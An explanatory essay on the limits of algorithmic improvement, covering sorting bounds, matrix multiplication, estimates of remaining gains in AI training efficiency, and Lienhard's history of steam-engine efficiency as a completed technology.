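Algorithms have limits that no hardware can remove. A reader called V_V, replying to VipulNaik's account of exponential growth, argued that every problem has a most efficient algorithm, and that any particular machine has a most efficient program for solving it, which programmers can't improve once they find it.

VipulNaik accepted this but replied that growth can still be exponential "over a range of time" while programmers deal with the more obvious inefficiencies. A forecast depends on how long that range is, which differs greatly between problems.

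Sorting is one of the few practical problems for which mathematicians know how far algorithms can improve. Three items can be in six orders. Each comparison of two items has two results, so two comparisons can distinguish at most four orders, and a method that always works needs at least three comparisons. In general, n items have n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and c comparisons can distinguish at most 2^c of them. Sorting by comparison therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons, which is close to n log₂ n for long lists.

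Sorting a million items takes a minimum of about 18.5 million comparisons. Merge sort takes at most about 19 million, while the simple method takes a trillion steps. Switching from the simple method to merge sort therefore achieved nearly all the possible improvement, and a perfect method could save only another 2.5 per cent of the comparisons.

Many other tasks have a simpler limit, the time needed to read the input. Finding which stretch of a list of numbers has the largest total, for example, requires reading every number. Looking up a name in an alphabetical list is an exception. By checking the name in the middle and discarding half the list each time, a program can find one name among a million in about 20 steps.

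For most practical problems, though, the best known method takes far more steps than any proved minimum. To prove a minimum, mathematicians have to rule out every faster method, including those nobody has thought of. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes 69 billion multiplications with the standard method, and Strassen's method can reduce this to about 14 billion. Any method has to read the 34 million numbers in the two matrices, and the best general lower bounds are not much higher than that. By this count, the remaining improvement could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 400-fold.

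### Getting round a proved limit

Even a proved limit applies only to the exact problem in the proof. The limit on sorting applies to programs that learn about the items only by comparing them. If the items are exam marks from 0 to 100, a program can count how many times each mark occurs and then write the marks out in order. Counting a million marks takes one pass through the list and no comparisons between marks.

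Accepting an approximate answer can reduce the work even further. A program has to read every record to find the exact share of a billion customers who live in cities. A random sample of 10,000 gives the share to within about one percentage point, 95 per cent of the time, and requires reading only one record in 100,000. Similarly, an airline may accept a schedule that costs at most 1 per cent more than the cheapest possible one, because a solver can often find such a schedule much sooner.

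These savings are consistent with the proofs because the program solves a different problem. But people who need a useful result may not care about the difference, so there can be more room to improve in practice than the mathematical limit suggests.

### How much better could AI training get?

The limit for AI training is harder to define because there is no fixed input or single correct output. A program that stores the answers to a test could get a perfect score with almost no training, and copying a finished model takes no training at all. A meaningful definition therefore has to specify which data and existing models developers may start with, and require testing the new model on tasks that were not in its training data.

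Some parts of the process have clearer limits, such as Byrnes's ceiling on tuning, but no one has identified a similar limit for learning itself. Forethought instead uses the human brain as a reference point and estimates the remaining gains in two steps.

The first compares a future AI model with a person. Forethought assumes that a human lifetime of learning takes the equivalent of 10^24 FLOP, and extends the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to estimate that GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP to train. If a calculation in GPT-6 were as useful as one in the brain, training would have to become 100,000 times as efficient (5 orders of magnitude) to match human learning.

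The second step is to estimate how far software could surpass the brain. People spend little of their lives on focused study, and their learning materials could be much better. The brain also evolved through blind search, and it had to fit in a skull and run on food. Forethought puts the combined gain from better data and better learning methods at another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 15. The midpoint of 12 is roughly twice the number for chips.

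Twelve orders of magnitude of improvement would take 12 years at Ho's best guess of a tenfold gain each year, or about 27 years at the 2.8-fold annual rate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*.

The weakest assumption is that software could learn 4 to 10 orders of magnitude more efficiently than the brain. The reasons given make some improvement over the brain plausible, but they don't establish its size. Evolution's blind search could have missed a threefold improvement or a millionfold one. No existing system shows how far software can surpass the brain, so the range is mostly informed guesswork, and Forethought describes the estimate as a rough research note.

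The figure for GPT-6 now also looks doubtful, because Kaplan puts most of Anthropic's 2026 models below 10^26 FLOP. If 10^26 were the right figure for the comparison, the gap between AI and human learning would be 2 orders of magnitude instead of 5, and the midpoint would fall from 12 to 9.

Epoch AI used a lower limit than Forethought in a forecasting model, based on a poll of its own staff. The poll implies a median of about 5 orders of magnitude from 2023 onward, with an 80 per cent range of about 2 to 12. Forethought's midpoint is near the top of that range. Progress at tenfold a year would reach Epoch AI's median in 2028, so a few more years at that rate would show that the median was too low.

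Epoch AI's model also needs a rule for how progress slows near the limit. If L is the limit and v is the gain that the exponential trend would have produced, the actual gain is

L × (1 − e^(−v/L)).

The table applies this to a limit of 100,000 and a trend of tenfold a year.

| Year | Gain on the exponential trend | Gain in the model | Growth in the model that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 995 | 10 times |
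| 4 | 10,000 | 9,516 | 9.6 times |
| 5 | 100,000 | 63,212 | 6.6 times |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 99,995 | 1.6 times |

Progress looks almost perfectly exponential until year 4 and has nearly stopped by year 6. This sudden slowdown comes from the formula, not from evidence about algorithms. If good ideas become harder to find as a method nears its limit, progress will slow earlier and more gradually.

### Completed technologies

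Steam power is an older technology whose exponential improvement ended. *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s* (Lienhard, 1979) calls a technology complete when further inventions can no longer keep improving it. For steam plants, improvement means higher thermal efficiency, the share of the fuel's energy that they turn into useful work.

Lienhard found that this efficiency grew about 2.5-fold every 30 years until roughly 1850, which means it doubled about every 23 years. The table compares that trend with some recorded efficiencies.

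| Year | Efficiency on the trend | Recorded efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1775 | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| 1792 | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| 1819 | 6.0% | 5.7% |
| 1843 | 12.5% | 14.2% |
| 1902 | 76% | 26.8% |
| 1912 | 103% | 24.8% |

The trend in steam-engine efficiency had to break by 1912, because continuing it would have required engines to produce more work than the energy in their fuel. The second law of thermodynamics sets a lower limit. A plant that takes in heat at 200°C and releases it at 27°C can convert at most 37 per cent of that heat into work. Taking in heat at 550°C raises the maximum to 64 per cent, but hotter steam needs stronger materials. Efficiency kept improving and nearly doubled between 1843 and 1902, but the old trend would have given a sixfold gain.

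Progress in other technologies ends when something replaces them. Mechanical clocks became about twice as accurate every 30 years for more than five centuries, until electrical and atomic clocks replaced them in the twentieth century.

Lienhard concludes from 14 examples that a technology improves at a constant exponential rate until engineers finish developing it or replace it, provided they still want to improve it and only their ingenuity limits them. Those conditions make the rule hard to disprove, because an investigator can explain any slowdown by saying that one of them no longer held. Chips are hard to fit to this rule, because their energy efficiency improved more slowly after 2000 even though engineers had neither finished developing them nor replaced them.

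Sorting by comparison is essentially complete by Lienhard's definition, at least in the number of comparisons it needs. When a method has no known limit, a slowdown in its improvement is weak evidence that it is complete, as the revival of the simplex method showed.
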